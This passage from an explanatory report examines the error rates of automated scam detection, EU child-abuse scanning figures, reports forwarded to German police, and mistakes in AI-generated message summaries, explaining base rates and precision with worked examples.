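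An overall error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages from one group and 1% of everybody else's. If the group sends 5% of the harmless messages, the overall rate is 1.05%, which is so close to 1% that the developer would hardly notice. Meta could test for this before release by running the model on harmless messages in different dialects.

### Do warnings stop people from losing money?

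A correct warning is useful only if the person acts on it. No published experiment seems to show whether Scam Alert, or any similar warning in a messenger, reduces the amount people lose. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the clearest sign that a victim would pay, which is a good argument for pausing the conversation. But the study leaves randomized experiments on pauses and warnings to future work. It also found that victims very rarely made a formal report, so counting complaints wouldn't settle whether warnings reduce losses.

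The evidence from other settings is mixed. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Some played an audio game that let them practice responding to scams, such as a caller asking for their PIN. Six to nine months later, the players were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text-message reminders alone had no measurable effect on people's ability to handle fraud, but players who also received the reminders filed more complaints with the regulator.

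Those reminders were general advice that could arrive at any time. Scam Alert interrupts a particular conversation just before the user replies, so it may work better. The Ugandan results still suggest that a warning should tell people what to do next. If someone messages Ben claiming to be from his bank, for example, the warning could tell him to call the number on his card.

More specific messages did help in an American trial. *Calling all fraud fighters* reports that the US Postal Inspection Service sent tailored letters to people who had already fallen for mail fraud. Among the 2,253 people in the trial, the letters reduced by five percentage points the share who responded to another mail scam within four months.

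*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an online experiment by Burke and colleagues (2022), in which a short video or text made people less interested in fraudulent investments. The effect faded but lasted at least six months. But the participants were judging imaginary offers, and nobody was pressuring them.

Banks have the most direct evidence of what people do with their money, but that evidence is easy to misread. According to The Paypers' *NAB adopts scam warnings and drives USD 48 mln in abandoned payments*, customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned $48.5 million in payments after seeing its alerts. Some of that money was probably meant for honest sellers, and some customers may have paid the scammer later in another way. Without a comparison group, the bank can't tell how much fraud the alerts prevented.

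*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, recommends aiming warnings at the payments most likely to be fraudulent, because slowing legitimate payments has costs for individuals and the economy. How well that targeting works again depends on the detector's false-positive rate.

A larger experiment could have answered several of these questions, but its registry lists no results. In *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, Li and Meng (2023) registered a trial with about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform. They planned to compare general warnings, personalized warnings, spoken warnings, a 15-minute wait, and a block that users could lift after verifying some details.

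### What Europe's scanning figures count

The fullest public figures on errors in detecting child abuse material come from companies that voluntarily scan unencrypted messages in the European Union. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the error rates these companies reported.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
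|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | A match with a known image that human review did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | A removal or account penalty that Meta reversed |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | A suspected new image or case of grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | An account penalty that LinkedIn reversed after an appeal |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Microsoft said it had too little data |

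The table can't show which company's detector is best. Meta's rate looks lower than Google's, but Meta counted as errors only the decisions it reversed after users appealed. In 2024, users appealed about 76,900 decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. If Meta wrongly removed a picture and the user didn't appeal, the removal counted as correct. LinkedIn's rate of zero is even less informative, because the company found only three abuse images in two years. Yubo's rate is much higher partly because it was looking for new images and grooming, which are harder to recognize than copies of known pictures.

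These rates measure the share of flags that were wrong. The false-positive rate in the scam example is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, which can be far smaller. The Commission confuses the two when it reports that Thorn, a child protection organization, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". A precision of 99% means that one flag in a hundred is wrong. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires knowing how common abuse images are.

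In 2024, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that many items would produce 9.6 million false flags. Even if it also found all 26,000 abuse images, fewer than 0.3% of its flags would be right. Microsoft's tools surely missed some material, but even if there were ten times as much, the share of correct flags would still be below 3%. For 99% of its flags to be right, a classifier that found all 26,000 images could make only about 260 false flags across the 9.6 billion items.

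Matching known images can come close to this. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Other matching systems may make far more false matches. The ordinary systems Jain and colleagues built for their experiment flagged nearly 3,000 harmless images per million.

Google's reviewers still rejected about one match in 200 in 2024. This figure and the PhotoDNA estimate could both be right, because the estimate concerns unrelated pictures that happen to match. Reviewers can also reject a correct match because the picture should never have been on the list or because they don't consider it abuse.

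Yubo reported that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 cases its software flagged as grooming. The Commission also cites a review of research in which detection methods reached an "accuracy" of 92%. That figure isn't comparable with Yubo's, because it counts every correct decision, including the harmless conversations a detector leaves alone. If one conversation in a thousand were grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

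The Commission concedes that the data are too poor to say definitely whether scanning is proportionate, then concludes that nothing indicates it isn't. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls it reckless to make the rules permanent on this basis. He is right that missing data can't justify mass scanning, but it also doesn't show that scanning fails, and the Commission says authorities identified thousands of children during the two years its report covers.

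### What reaches the German police

Companies send most of their findings to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, which forwards them to police around the world. Germany's federal police received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, according to a 2025 joint press release by the country's interior ministry (BMI), federal police (BKA) and child abuse commissioner (UBSKM). Of these, 106,353 concerned something that might be a crime under German law, while the other 48% did not.

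The 48% can be consistent with error rates below 1% because it is not a false-positive rate for any detector. A company's software may correctly find what the company told it to look for, and the content may still be legal in Germany. The reports also come from many companies and can include findings from classifiers or complaints from users. The distinction hardly matters to people reported when no crime had taken place, because police still received their private pictures or messages. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objects that many of these people are minors.

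The reports also produce real leads. In 2023, 89,336 of them were relevant under German law, and the number later rose, according to a parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025). But the federal police passed cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times in 2024, its president told reporters, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports may have concerned the same suspect, and others may have contained too little information to identify anyone.

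Meister (2026) found in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that German police were still getting more than 500 reports a day in June, about half of them irrelevant to criminal law.

Human review protects people from a detector's errors only if reviewers look at the material, and police can add errors of their own. The same month, Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, described how the federal police had accused a web hosting company of distributing child pornography. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Officers had evidently not watched them, and the police admitted the mistake only after Meister asked about it.

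### Mistakes in summaries

A summary can tell the reader something untrue, which is a different kind of error from a false positive. In December 2024, soon after Apple began using AI to shorten iPhone notifications, the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The next month, another summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played.

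Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and put the remaining summaries in italics to distinguish them from the original text. It brought news summaries back as an option in iOS 26 that September, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. Summaries of personal messages remained available throughout, although a mistake in those can do just as much harm.

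Those news errors came to light because the BBC knew what it had written and many people could compare the two versions. Nobody is in that position with a family chat. Suppose Amira writes that her test "wasn't the all-clear we hoped for", and the summary Ben reads says she got the all-clear. He sees no reason to worry, so he doesn't call her. Amira doesn't know that a summary exists, so she can't correct it and may conclude that he doesn't care.

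Meta doesn't appear to have published an error rate for WhatsApp's summaries. As with Incognito Chat, it can't check real summaries. It could test the feature on invented chats, but those may not contain enough of the sarcasm, private jokes and half-finished arguments that make a family group hard to summarize.

Even a low error rate adds up for frequent users. If one summary in a hundred contained a serious mistake and Ben read one summary a day, he would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one serious mistake within a year. At one in a thousand, the chance would be about 31%. WhatsApp could make these mistakes easier to catch by linking each sentence of a summary to the messages it is based on, so that Ben could tap the good news about Amira and read what she wrote.
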